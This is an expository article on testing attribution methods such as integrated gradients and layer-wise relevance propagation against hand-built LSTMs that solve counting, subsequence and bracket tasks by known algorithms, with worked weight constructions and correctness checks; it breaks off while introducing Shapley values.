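# How attribution methods behave on LSTMs that solve formal-language tasks by a known algorithm

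## Background: LSTMs, formal languages and attribution scores

An attribution method scores each part of a neural network's input for its contribution to one of the network's outputs. When the input is a string of symbols, researchers usually display the scores as colours over the string, in a picture called a heatmap. People use heatmaps to find the words that influenced a classifier's answer, to debug models, and to detect models that get right answers for bad reasons. These uses all require the heatmap to be correct, which is hard to check.

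For *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, Hao (2020) built small networks by setting their weights by hand, so the algorithm inside each one was known. The networks are LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which process a sequence one symbol at a time and were a standard tool for language tasks until transformers mostly replaced them. Each network solves a simple task on strings. Hao ran five popular attribution methods on the networks, and all five produced wrong heatmaps in some cases.

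### Why a heatmap is hard to judge

Suppose a network labels a film review negative and an attribution heatmap highlights the word "Tuesday". The network may actually use that word, in which case the heatmap has revealed a flaw in the network, or the word may have no effect and the attribution method is wrong. With an ordinary network nobody can tell which, because nobody knows how the network reached its answer.

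In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to distinguish three types of brain tumour on scans where radiologists had outlined the tumour. On pituitary tumours the classifiers were right more than 94% of the time, yet the hottest pixel of the heatmap fell inside the tumour in fewer than 13% of cases. The heatmaps may have been inaccurate, or the classifiers may have used other parts of the scan, since earlier work had shown that anatomy and the choice of slice reveal the tumour type in this dataset. Akter and colleagues say their results do not establish whether features outside the tumour contribute.

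Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) ran into the same difficulty when they introduced integrated gradients, one of the five methods, in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. They found no empirical test that could separate a bad method from a bad model, so they relied instead on axioms that a good method should satisfy. One test is to alter the highest-scoring pixels and see whether the network's output drops, but it may drop only because the altered image resembles nothing in the training data. Another is to measure how much of the heatmap lies inside a box that a person drew around the object, but the surroundings sometimes affect the prediction too.

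There is still no agreed test of attribution methods. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, cite a review that counted more than 400 evaluation metrics. They also distinguish the features that determine the correct label in the data from the features that influence the model's prediction. A heatmap is supposed to show what influences the prediction, even if those features are irrelevant to the correct label.

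Knowing the algorithm removes this doubt. For example, a network might be built to output True when a string contains an a with a b somewhere after it. If its input is aacb, the network doesn't rely on the c, so a heatmap that highlights the c must reflect an error in the attribution method.

### How an LSTM processes a string

An LSTM carries two vectors from one symbol to the next: the cell state $c_t$, which serves as its memory, and the hidden state $h_t$, which is the part of the memory that the rest of the network receives. At time step $t$ the input is a vector $x_t$, and the update, in the form that Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, give, is

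$$
\begin{aligned}
f_t &= \sigma(W_f h_{t-1} + U_f x_t + b_f)\\
i_t &= \sigma(W_i h_{t-1} + U_i x_t + b_i)\\
o_t &= \sigma(W_o h_{t-1} + U_o x_t + b_o)\\
g_t &= \tanh(W_g h_{t-1} + U_g x_t + b_g)\\
c_t &= f_t \odot c_{t-1} + g_t \odot i_t\\
h_t &= o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)
\end{aligned}
$$

The $W$s, $U$s and $b$s are the weights. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, $\tanh$ maps it to a value between −1 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The forget gate $f_t$ multiplies the old memory, so a value of 1 keeps it and a value of 0 erases it. The input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the cell input $g_t$ enters the memory, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the memory enters $h_t$. Both states start at zero.

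After the last symbol, at time $T$, a linear layer turns the hidden state $h_T$ into one number per class, called a logit, using $\hat{y} = W_y h_T + b_y$. The class with the largest logit is the network's answer. An attribution method explains one logit at a time.

Here is one unit processing the string ab. Say that an a makes the cell input $\tanh(0.5) = 0.462$, that a b makes it −0.462, and that all three gates receive the constant input 2, which gives each of them the value $\sigma(2) = 0.881$. Then

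$$
\begin{aligned}
c_1 &= 0.881 \times 0 + 0.881 \times 0.462 = 0.407, & h_1 &= 0.881 \times \tanh(0.407) = 0.340\\
c_2 &= 0.881 \times 0.407 - 0.881 \times 0.462 = -0.049, & h_2 &= 0.881 \times \tanh(-0.049) = -0.043
\end{aligned}
$$

The unit almost works as a counter that goes up for an a and down for a b. It doesn't return to zero because the forget gate is below 1, so the cell state loses part of the a's contribution before the b's is subtracted. If all gates were 1, the cell state would rise to 0.462 after the a and return to 0 after the b.

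A gate gets that close to 1 only when its input is very large. Hao uses an input of 50 in the networks for two of the three tasks, and $\sigma(50)$ is about $2 \times 10^{-22}$ below 1, so ordinary computer arithmetic rounds it to 1. The sigmoid is nearly flat at such large inputs. Its slope is 0.25 at an input of 0, about 0.105 at 2, and about $2 \times 10^{-22}$ at 50. A sigmoid or tanh unit is saturated when its input is so large that its slope is almost zero.

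Saturation makes the computation clean but causes problems for any method that uses slopes. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so a slope-based method gives $x$ no credit, even though $x$ is the only reason the output is 1 and not 0.

Saturation occurs in trained LSTMs as well as hand-written ones. In *How LSTM Encodes Syntax*, Shibata, Uchiumi and Mochihashi (2020) trained LSTMs on newspaper text and found forget gates clustered near 0 and 1, memory updates near −1, 0 and 1, and cell states whose distribution peaked at whole numbers.

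### From symbols to vectors and back to one score

A network takes numbers as input, so Hao gives each symbol a one-hot vector, which is all zeros except for a 1 at the symbol's position. With the alphabet a, b, c, d, the symbol a becomes (1, 0, 0, 0) and c becomes (0, 0, 1, 0). A string of five symbols is then a table with five rows and four columns.

The attribution methods produce a score $R_{t,i}$ for every entry $i$ of every row $t$, twenty scores in this case, while a reader wants five. Hao adds up each row:

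$$R_t = \sum_i R_{t,i}$$

The sum keeps the signs, so scores of 0.4 for one entry and −0.4 for another cancel out in the symbol's score. Arras and colleagues also sum over entries for most methods, but for the plain gradient they square each entry first. Squaring prevents cancellation but removes the distinction between evidence for a class and evidence against it. Two studies can therefore use the same method name for different quantities.

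### Three tasks and the machines that solve them

A formal language is a set of strings defined by an exact rule, such as "all strings with equal numbers of a's and b's". Computer scientists classify these languages by the kind of machine, and especially the kind of memory, needed to recognise them. Formal languages are useful for testing networks because the correct answer is always clear and the difficulty is understood. Hao uses three tasks, each of which needs a different kind of memory.

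The counting task is to decide whether a string of a's and b's has more a's than b's. The string aaab is True, while ab and bbbba are False. A single counter is enough memory to solve the task. The algorithm adds 1 for each a, subtracts 1 for each b, and answers True if the final count is at least 1. The order of the symbols doesn't affect the answer, and the count can grow with the length of the string.

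In the subsequence task, a string is True if it contains ab, bc, cd or dc in that order, with gaps allowed, and False otherwise. For example, acb is True because a b follows an a, and aaa is False. The task tests memory over long distances because the two symbols can be arbitrarily far apart, but very little information has to be remembered between them. A finite-state automaton, a machine that is always in one of a fixed number of states and moves between them as symbols arrive, can solve the task with nine states. An a can never complete a pair, so the automaton only has to track which of b, c and d would complete one. That gives eight combinations, plus a ninth state for when a pair has already been found.

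For the bracket task, the input is the beginning of a correctly nested string of round and square brackets, and the network has to name the closing bracket that must come next, or answer None if nothing is open. After `[([]` the answer is `)`, because the round bracket is the last one still open. The natural machine for this task uses a stack, a hierarchical memory where each opening bracket goes on top and each closing bracket removes the top item. A total or a short list of facts would not be enough, because the machine must recover the open brackets in reverse order.

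Of these machines, counters suit an LSTM very well. *Sequential Neural Networks as Automata* (Merrill, 2019) analyses what happens as all the weights grow without limit and every gate saturates. Each cell then either keeps or erases its old value and adds −1, 0 or 1, which is nearly the definition of a counter. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, found that LSTMs also learn to count in training. They trained ten-unit LSTMs to recognise strings of some number of a's followed by equally many b's, and plots of the cell states show particular units rising through the a's and falling through the b's. The counts were slightly off because, as in the worked example above, the gates did not fully saturate, so a step up and a step down did not quite cancel.

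Stacks are harder for LSTMs. Merrill proves that a fully saturated LSTM cannot recognise even the language of strings followed by a marker and their mirror image, a standard task for a stack. The survey *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) reports matching experiments, in which trained LSTMs handle one type of bracket but not several. However, Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, trained an LSTM with 20 units to perfect accuracy on strings with two types of bracket. Their strings had at most 20 symbols and limited nesting, which probably explains the difference, because a stack with a maximum height, such as Hao's, has only finitely many possible contents.

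Hao built four networks for the three tasks: a counting network with one unit, a stack network for the bracket task, and two networks for the subsequence task. The subsequence counter network uses seven counters, and the subsequence automaton network simulates a finite-state automaton. These last two networks give the same answers by different algorithms, so any difference between their heatmaps must come from their internals rather than from the task.

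### The five methods

In Hao's versions, each of the methods fits in a sentence:

- Saliency measures how fast the logit changes when one input entry changes by a tiny amount.
- Gradient times input multiplies that rate of change by the entry's own value.
- Integrated gradients averages the rate of change along a straight path from a baseline, an input that stands for "nothing there", to the actual input, and multiplies the average by the distance that the entry covered.
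- Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the logit and moves it backwards through the network, layer by layer, dividing it at each unit among the inputs in proportion to what they contributed.
- Occlusion replaces part of the input with zeros and records how much the logit drops.

Hao's baseline is also all zeros. In a one-hot code, the zero vector corresponds to no symbol, so it is a reasonable stand-in for absence, though it is still an input with effects of its own.

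### Hand-built networks and trained networks

Hao chose every weight in the networks by hand so that each LSTM would carry out an algorithm fixed in advance, which means the algorithm is known. The networks were not trained; training adjusts weights automatically until the outputs fit a set of examples.

Researchers have to infer a trained network's algorithm from evidence, which can be strong. Arras and colleagues trained one-unit LSTMs to add or subtract two numbers hidden among irrelevant ones, and kept only those whose mean squared error stayed below 0.0001. A network that accurate must be using the two numbers. For text classifiers, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) credits Bastings and colleagues with a protocol in which researchers plant certain words in the training data as shortcuts to the label, verify that the trained model relies on them, and check whether the attribution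 method ranks them near the top. Jumelet and Zuidema call such trained models "grey boxes" and Hao's hand-built ones "glass boxes".

Perfect test accuracy is strong evidence that a network has learned a formal language's grammar, but it is not proof. Jumelet and Zuidema argue that a network with perfect accuracy must have learned the grammar, because no simpler strategy solves the task completely. However, the LSTM of Weiss and colleagues scored 100% on 1,000 test strings with up to roughly 200 a's and 200 b's, then began to make mistakes once there were more than 256 of each. It had learned to count, though not exactly, and the test strings were too short to show this. We have much less evidence about what most trained networks have learned. The tumour classifiers are typical, in that their accuracy is high but we have no independent knowledge of what produces it.

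A method that fails on a hand-built network has definitely failed, but hand-built networks are less realistic than trained ones, and the method may not fail equally often on both. Results can also transfer poorly from one task to another. When Jumelet and Zuidema scored pairs of symbols instead of single ones, an all-zero baseline did poorly on their bracket strings but was among the best on a language model judging English sentences.

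Later work on transformers has tried to combine a known algorithm with realistic weights. Tracr is a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, much as Hao turned algorithms into LSTMs. The resulting weights are very unlike learned ones, so InterpBench contains such transformers retrained to preserve the known algorithm while bringing the weights closer to those produced by ordinary training. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) builds on InterpBench with a set of 84 transformer circuits in which AI agents have to work out what each component does.

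## Building an LSTM whose algorithm is known

To build an LSTM by hand, one first decides what each entry of the cell state should mean, then finds weights that make each symbol update the entries accordingly. Hao's networks rely mainly on two constants. A large constant, $m$, holds gates open or shut, since $\sigma(m)$ is nearly 1 and $\sigma(-m)$ is nearly 0. A small constant, $u$, sets the size of a counter step, so a symbol with weight $u$ adds $v = \tanh(u)$ to the memory. Hao lists the weights in an appendix but prints few of the values they produce, so most of the intermediate numbers in the following runs are computed from the weights rather than quoted from the paper.

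### One unit that counts

The counting network has a single unit. Its three gates ignore the input and always receive $m = 50$, so they stay at 1. Only the cell input depends on the symbol:

$$g_t = \tanh\left(u\begin{bmatrix}1 & -1\end{bmatrix}x_t\right), \qquad u = 0.5$$

An a therefore adds $v = \tanh(0.5) = 0.462$ to the cell state, and a b subtracts the same amount. No weight connects the previous hidden state to anything, so the network remembers the past only through its cell state, which always equals $v$ times the number of a's minus the number of b's. On aaabb it runs like this:

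| Symbol | Count | Cell state $c_t$ | Hidden state $h_t = \tanh(c_t)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0.462 | 0.432 |
| a | 2 | 0.924 | 0.728 |
| a | 3 | 1.386 | 0.882 |
| b | 2 | 0.924 | 0.728 |
| b | 1 | 0.462 | 0.432 |

The logit for True is the final hidden state, which is 0.432 for aaabb. The logit for False is a constant, which Hao gives as $\tanh(v)/2$ (0.216) in the main text and $v/2$ (0.231) in the appendix. Both values produce the same answers because they lie between 0 and 0.432, the True logits for counts of 0 and 1. The network answers True for aaabb. One more b would return the cell state to 0 and change the answer to False.

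The hidden state rises more and more slowly as the count grows, and it can never exceed 1. The True logit is therefore not proportional to the count. This doesn't affect the answer, which depends only on which side of the threshold the logit is on.

### Seven counters for the subsequence task

The subsequence counter network needs a memory of which symbols have occurred and a way to notice when a new symbol completes a pair. Counters 1 to 4 count the a's, b's, c's and d's. Counters 5, 6 and 7 count the b's, c's and d's that complete one of the task's four pairs. With $u = 0.7$, so that $v = 0.604$, the cell input is

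$$
g_t = \tanh\left(u\begin{bmatrix}
1&0&0&0\\
0&1&0&0\\
0&0&1&0\\
0&0&0&1\\
0&1&0&0\\
0&0&1&0\\
0&0&0&1
\end{bmatrix}x_t\right)
$$

A b, for example, offers a step of $v$ to counter 2 and another to counter 5. Counter 2 should always take the step, but counter 5 should take it only if there has already been an a. The input gate makes this decision. It is permanently open for the first four counters, and for the other three it depends on the previous hidden state:

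$$
\begin{aligned}
i_{5} &= \sigma\big(m(2h_{1} - 1)\big)\\
i_{6} &= \sigma\big(m(2(h_{2} + h_{4}) - 1)\big)\\
i_{7} &= \sigma\big(m(2h_{3} - 1)\big)
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $h_1$ to $h_4$ are the hidden values of the four symbol counters after the previous symbol. If the string has no a so far, $h_1 = 0$ and the input to counter 5's gate is $-m = -50$, which shuts the gate. Once $h_1$ is above 0.5, the input is positive and the gate opens. Counter 6 depends on both $h_2$ and $h_4$ because a c can complete either bc or dc. The forget and output gates are always open, so a counter never loses any of its count.

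On acb the counters run like this:

| Symbol | Counter 1 (a's) | Counter 2 (b's) | Counter 3 (c's) | Gate of counter 5 | Counter 5 | Counter 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.604 | 0 | 0 | 0.000 | 0 | 0 |
| c | 0.604 | 0 | 0.604 | 0.982 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0.604 | 0.604 | 0.604 | 0.982 | 0.594 | 0 |

The a raises counter 1 to 0.604, whose hidden value is $\tanh(0.604) = 0.540$. The gate of counter 5 then receives $50 \times (2 \times 0.540 - 1) = 4.0$ and opens to 0.982. The c does not increment counter 5, even though the gate is open. It would increment counter 6, but that counter's gate is shut because there has been no b or d. The b then adds $0.982 \times 0.604 = 0.593$ to counter 5.

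The True logit is the sum $h_5 + h_6 + h_7$, which here is $\tanh(0.594) = 0.533$. The False logit is again a constant, either 0.270 or 0.302 depending on which of Hao's two formulas one uses. The True logit is larger in both cases, so the network answers True.

Hao illustrates the design with aaabbc, after which the seven counters should hold $v$ times 3, 2, 1, 0, 2, 1 and 0. The weights give these values because three a's raise $h_1$ to 0.948 and two b's raise $h_2$ to 0.836, which opens both gates almost completely. A single earlier symbol opens the gate slightly less, to 0.982 for counter 5. The gate's slope there is about 0.017, so it isn't really saturated, even though $m$ is 50.

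### How large a counter step must be

The gate of counter 5 opens only when $h_1$ exceeds 0.5, and a single a sets $h_1$ to $\tanh(v) = \tanh(\tanh(u))$. One a is therefore enough only if

$$\tanh(\tanh(u)) > 0.5$$

Solving this from the outside in gives $\tanh(u) > 0.549$ and then $u > 0.617$. Hao's choice of 0.7 is slightly above this limit. The constant $m$ cannot compensate for a step below the limit, because it multiplies the whole difference $2h_1 - 1$. If that difference is negative, a larger $m$ closes the gate further.

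The limit matters because Hao also varies $u$ from 0.6 to 64, to see how saturation affects heatmaps for the string accb, and describes the resulting networks as identical classifiers. The smallest value is below the limit. The following table sets the True logits that Hao reports for accb beside the gate values and False logits that follow from the weights:

| $u$ | $v$ | Gate of counter 5 after one a | True logit | False logit, $\tanh(v)/2$ | False logit, $v/2$ | Answer |
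|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.537 | 0.284 | 0.151 | 0.245 | 0.269 | False |
| 0.7 | 0.604 | 0.982 | 0.533 | 0.270 | 0.302 | True |
| 0.8 | 0.664 | 1.000 | 0.581 | 0.291 | 0.332 | True |
| 1 | 0.762 | 1.000 | 0.642 | 0.321 | 0.381 | True |

At $u = 0.6$ the gate receives $50 \times (2 \times 0.491 - 1) = -0.9$ and is only about a quarter open. Counter 5 gets 0.152 instead of 0.537. The True logit is then 0.151, which is lower than the False logit under either formula, so the network wrongly outputs False for accb, which contains ab as a subsequence.

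This error is easy to miss because the same network classifies aacb and abb correctly. In aacb, two a's raise $h_1$ to 0.791 and open the gate. In abb, two steps of 0.152 are enough to pass the threshold. The network fails when the only pair consists of one earlier symbol and one later symbol. Comparisons of heatmaps across values of $u$ should therefore exclude the network with $u = 0.6$, because it computes a different classification and its heatmap may differ for that reason alone.

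Changing the recurrent weight from $2m$ to $4m$ would remove the problem. The gate would then open whenever $h_1$ exceeded 0.25, and any $u$ above about 0.26 would work.

### The same task as a finite-state automaton

The subsequence automaton network has one unit for each pair of state and symbol, so the automaton's nine states and four symbols require 36 units. After each symbol, only the unit for the automaton's current state and the symbol just read should be active. The construction resembles one that Korsky and Berwick published in 2019 for simpler recurrent networks.

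At each step, the cell input gives every unit that belongs to the current symbol $u = 1$, and so $v = 0.762$. If the symbol is c, this applies to nine units, one for each state. The input gate then opens only for the unit with the correct next state. The forget gate receives $-m$ and is always shut, so the old cell state disappears at every step. Earlier steps can affect later ones only through the previous hidden state, which helps set the input gate.

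Write $\delta(q', x)$ for the state that the automaton enters when it is in state $q'$ and reads $x$, and $q_0$ for its starting state. The input gate of the unit for state $q$ and symbol $x$ has the bias

$$
b_{q,x} = \begin{cases} m & \text{if } \delta(q_0, x) = q\\ -m & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}
$$

Before the first symbol the hidden state is all zeros, so the bias alone sets the gate, and it opens the units that the automaton can enter from its starting state. Later on, the bias has to give way to the actual previous state. Hao arranges this by subtracting it in the recurrent weight from the unit for $q'$ and $x'$:

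$$
W_{(q,x),(q',x')} = \begin{cases} m - b_{q,x} & \text{if } \delta(q', x) = q\\ -m - b_{q,x} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}
$$

The active unit's hidden value is $\tanh(0.762) = 0.642$. If it were exactly 1, the bias would cancel and the gate would receive $m$ or $-m$, but at 0.642 part of the bias remains. In the worst case, where the bias has the wrong sign, the gate receives $0.642 \times 2m - m = 0.284m$, or 14.2 when $m = 50$. This still opens the gate almost completely. The sign is right as long as the hidden value exceeds 0.5, the same condition as in the counter network, and $u = 1$ satisfies it easily.

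Each state is named here after the symbols that would complete a pair. On the input acb, the a takes the automaton from its starting state to the state {b}, and the unit for {b} and a becomes active. At the c, the gate lets the unit for {b, d} and c become active, because a b would now complete ab and a d would complete cd. The b then activates the unit for the accepting state and b. At each step, the active unit has a hidden value of 0.642 and every other unit is at almost exactly 0.

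The True logit is the sum of the hidden values of all units for the accepting state, and the False logit is the sum of the rest. For acb, the True logit is 0.642 and the False logit is approximately 0.

### Counters or an automaton

The automaton network is larger than the counter network, with 36 units against seven, but anyone who can write down a finite automaton can fill in the network's weights mechanically from the transition table. The counter network depends on the insight that, for this task, counting the symbols that complete a pair is enough. However, LSTMs are well suited to counting, as Merrill found.

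The main reason to build both networks is that they store the past differently. In the counter network, the symbol *a* changes counter 1, and the cell state carries that change unchanged to the end of the string. In the automaton network, the cell state carries nothing forward, so the influence of *a* has to pass through the input gates again at every later symbol. The gradients of those gates are close to zero, which makes the automaton network hard for any gradient-based method.

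The two networks also give different logits. The counter network's True logit increases with the number of pairs, from 0.533 for acb to $0.836 + 0.540 = 1.376$ for aaabbc. The automaton network's True logit is 0.642 for both strings, because the automaton enters its accepting state at the first pair and stays there. Each heatmap explains a logit, so some differences between the two networks' heatmaps could be legitimate.

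The two networks also respond differently to the zero vector. In the counter network, a zero vector adds nothing and erases nothing, so it has the same effect as skipping a symbol. In the automaton network, it also adds nothing, but the forget gate erases the old state. The hidden state returns to all zeros, which is the code for the starting state, and the network loses all information about earlier symbols. This difference matters for occlusion, which uses the zero vector.

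### A stack in 2k + 1 units

An LSTM has no operation that moves items up or down a stack. Hao's stack network, which has room for $k$ open brackets, therefore uses $2k + 1$ units with fixed roles. Unit $k$ holds the top bracket, as 1 if it is round and −1 if it is square. Units 1 to $k-1$ hold the brackets beneath it, from the bottom up, with 0 for an empty place. The next $k$ units record the height of the stack, and the last unit records whether the stack is empty.

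After a closing bracket, the network has to find the highest remaining item and put it on top. Hao does this with powers of two. Let $\alpha_t$ be 1 for an opening round bracket, −1 for an opening square bracket, and 0 for any closing bracket. The cell input of the top unit is then

$$
g_{k,t} = \tanh\left(m\left(2^k\alpha_t + \sum_{j=1}^{k-1} 2^{j} h_{j,t-1}\right)\right)
$$

An opening bracket contributes $\pm 2^k$, which outweighs everything else in the sum, so the new bracket goes on top. For a closing bracket, this term is zero, and the highest occupied place $j$ decides the sign of the sum because its coefficient, $2^j$, is greater than $2 + 4 + \dots + 2^{j-1}$. Multiplying by $m$ then turns the sign into 1 or −1. (Hao's main text has $2^{j-1}$ where the appendix has $2^j$, but this does not change the sign.) The top unit's forget gate is always closed, so the old top item is erased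 after each symbol.

An opening bracket also has to push the old top item down into the first free place. The cell input carries a copy of that item to all of the lower places, and the input gate selects one. The network finds this place from the hidden values $n_1, \dots, n_k$ of the height units. If the height is $s$, the first $s$ values are high and the rest are 0, so the difference $n_j - n_{j+1}$ is large only at $j = s$. The input gate of place $j$ opens if this difference exceeds 0.5 and the symbol is an opening bracket. On a closing bracket, the forget gate uses the same differences to erase the lower item that has just moved to the top and to remove one unit of height.

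A stack with $k = 3$ is enough to run `[([]`. The table gives the cell state after each symbol:

| Symbol | Places 1 and 2 | Top | Height units | Empty unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `[` | 0, 0 | −1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| `(` | −1, 0 | 1 | 2, 1, 0 | −1 |
| `[` | −1, 1 | −1 | 3, 1, 1 | −1 |
| `]` | −1, 0 | 1 | 3, 1, 0 | −1 |

In the last step, the two lower places have hidden values of −0.762 and 0.762, because $\tanh(1) = 0.762$. The sum for the top unit is $2 \times (-0.762) + 4 \times 0.762 = 1.52$, which is positive, so the round bracket becomes the new top. The logit for `)` is the hidden value of the top unit, 0.762. The logit for `]` is the negative of that value, −0.762, and the logit for None is the hidden value of the empty unit, also −0.762. The logit for `)` is the largest, so the network correctly outputs `)`.

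The first height unit gains another 1 at every opening bracket, although Hao describes the height units as holding only 1s and 0s. Its input gate must always be open, or the height could never rise from 0, and its forget gate does not clear it until the stack is empty. This is harmless for the places on the stack, because the unit's hidden value stays below 1. Its difference from the next unit is therefore at most 0.238, under the 0.5 that would open a gate by mistake.

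The empty unit has a real fault, which also follows from the weights. Its cell input is

$$
g_{2k+1,t} = \tanh\left(m\left(2 - 2|\alpha_t| - \sum_{j=1}^{k} n_{j,t-1}\right)\right)
$$

On a closing bracket, this should be positive if the stack held one item before the bracket and not positive if it held more. In Hao's explanation, each height unit contributes exactly 1, so two items give $2 - 2 = 0$. But the actual hidden values are smaller. For `(()`, the two height units are at 0.964 and 0.762 before the last bracket, which gives $2 - 0.964 - 0.762 = 0.274$. Multiplying this by $m$ sets the empty unit to 1 although one bracket is still open. The logits for `)` and None are then both 0.762, equal to many decimal places.

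The same near-tie occurs whenever a closing bracket leaves exactly one bracket open. It doesn't disturb later steps, because the empty unit feeds into nothing except the output. None of the strings for which Hao displays bracket heatmaps ends in such a position. Replacing the constant 2 in the bias with 1.5 would fix the near-tie. The limit on nesting, however, is part of the design. If more than $k$ brackets are open, the network has no free place for the old top item and loses it.

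### Checking that a network solves its task

Hao states that all four networks solve their tasks perfectly. The near-tie after `(()` is a reason to check a network even when every weight has a stated purpose. Running it on random strings is an obvious but weak check. Hao built versions of the counting network with smaller values of $m$ and measured their accuracy on 1,000 random strings that each had equal numbers of a's and b's at some point. Accuracy was 90.1% at $m = 4$, 96.1% at 5, 99.8% at 6 and 100.0% from 7 upwards.

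The version with $m = 7$ is still not correct. Its forget gate is $\sigma(7) = 0.9991$, so the cell state loses about a thousandth of its value at every step, and early symbols end up counting for less than late ones. For a string of $n + 1$ a's followed by $n$ b's, the final cell state is

$$
c = \frac{\sigma(m)\,v}{1-f}\left(2f^n - f^{2n+1} - 1\right), \qquad f = \sigma(m)
$$

With 30 a's and 29 b's, this comes to 0.093 instead of 0.462. The True logit is then also 0.093, well below the False logit, so the network wrongly answers False. At $m = 4$, six a's and five b's are enough to cause the same error. Random strings rarely contain such long runs, which is presumably why the test did not expose the fault at $m = 7$.

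A better check is an argument that covers every string. In the counting network with $m = 50$, the gates are 1, so the cell state must equal $v$ times the count. In the subsequence counter network with $u = 0.7$, the hidden value of each symbol counter is either 0 or at least 0.540, so the gates of counters 5 to 7 are either shut, at about $10^{-22}$, or open, at 0.982 or more. A string with no pair adds almost nothing to those counters, while a string with a pair gives a True logit of at least 0.533. The False logit lies between the True logits in these two cases for any string of up to about $10^{21}$ symbols.

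Checking the automaton network means confirming that the right unit becomes active for each of the 36 combinations of previous state and next symbol. Small errors don't build up over a long string, because the network erases its cell state and writes a new value of nearly 0.762 at every step. The stack network is harder to reason about, but trying all short inputs is quick. Of the 24 valid bracket-string prefixes with one to three symbols, four produce the near-tie: `(()`, `([]`, `[()` and `[[]`.

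In *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021) trained recurrent networks to be accurate and as simple as possible. The resulting networks were transparent enough that the researchers could prove some of them correct for every input sequence. *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (2024) describes a hand-built LSTM with three hidden units for strings of a's followed by equally many b's. This LSTM gives the correct probability for each next symbol at any length, whereas the best network of that kind found by training first failed at 73 a's.

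Some of this work is now automatic. *Spec2Weights* (2026) certifies 12 of 15 networks that a language model wrote from plain-language specifications, each on a stated range of inputs. For recurrent networks, it uses induction. If one step is correct from any permitted state and leads to another permitted state, a run of any length is correct. The certificates also specify where a network stops being exact. For example, one network that computes shortest paths is exact if and only if the distance is at most 4,096. A similar certificate for the stack network would have to state the maximum nesting depth.

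Language models can also help build such networks. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra write the weights of networks that play the game Breakout. The weights it wrote look much like Hao's. About 4% are non-zero, and these have a median size of 10 and a maximum of 1,000, so units act as switches. In a network trained by reinforcement learning, nearly all weights were non-zero and their median size was 0.08. Two language models then translated Astra's network back into ordinary code, which chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. Goworek and colleagues suggest that such networks could provide more varied test cases for interpretability methods, but add that their relevance to trained networks has yet to be established.

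Recurrent networks can also be built to count. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026), in *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, asked Astra to rewrite counting networks as GRUs, which, unlike LSTMs, have no separate cell state that can grow without limit. The counts had to stay exact for up to about a million steps, and Astra succeeded in all 40 cases. In three of them, it stored the same count at several small scales and combined the copies to cancel the errors caused by the saturating units' nonlinearity.

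## Deciding what a correct heatmap looks like

Even when we know a network's algorithm, we have to decide what the attribution scores should measure before we can say what score each symbol should get. Hao makes this decision separately for each task.

In the counting task, Hao expects all symbols to get scores of roughly the same size, with opposite signs for a and b. In the subsequence task, a symbol should get a nonzero score if and only if it belongs to one of the listed subsequences, so in acb the a and the b should get nonzero scores and the c should get zero. In the bracket task, the last unclosed bracket, which is the round one in `[([]`, should get the score with the largest absolute value.

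The bracket rule doesn't determine the scores for `[()]`, where every bracket is closed and the answer is None. The counting rule fixes only the relative sizes of the scores. Completeness, which requires the scores to sum to the output minus the output at the baseline, would fix their actual sizes. The True logit is 0.432 for aaabb and 0 at the baseline, so three positive and two negative scores of equal size must each have a magnitude of 0.432.

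The counting rule also reflects the algorithm more than the answers. Every symbol moves the counter by the same amount, but deleting any a from aaabb changes the answer to False, while deleting a b leaves the answer unchanged.

### What "relevant" can mean

The string aacb is True because it contains ab twice, and Hao counts both a's and the b as relevant. That is only one reasonable reading of the word. The following table compares three readings, on aacb and on the shorter string abb:

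| A symbol is relevant if... | aacb | abb |
|---|---|---|
| deleting it alone changes the answer | b | a |
| it belongs to a listed subsequence | both a's and b | all three |
| its arrival raises a counter that the output reads | b | both b's |

In aacb, either a can be deleted because the other still forms a pair with the b. Only the b raises counter 5, which feeds the True logit in the subsequence counter network. Deletion and counter-raising therefore both pick out the b in aacb, but in abb they have no symbol in common. The c in aacb is irrelevant on every reading, so a method that highlights it is wrong.

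Two of these readings have formal counterparts. In *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions*, Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2026) look for minimal sets of positions whose symbols guarantee an automaton's answer, whatever symbols fill the other positions. For aacb, these are the first a with the b and the second a with the b. They also look for minimal sets of positions where changing the symbols can change the answer, which for aacb are the b alone and the two a's together. Deletion picks out the one-symbol sets of the second kind, while Hao's reading collects every symbol that appears in a set of the first kind.

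Cuartas Granada and colleagues score each symbol by the fraction of sufficient sets that contain it. In aacb, each a gets 1/2, the c gets 0 and the b gets 1.

### Dividing the credit with Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who earn it together. Here the players are the four symbols of aacb. The payoff for a group of symbols is 1 if the string still contains a listed subsequence after we delete all the other symbols, and 0 otherwise. We add the symbols one at a time, each in its original place in the string, and credit each one with the change in payoff. A symbol's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders.

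Write $v(S)$ for the earnings of a group $S$ and $n$ for the number of players. The value of player $i$ is then

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

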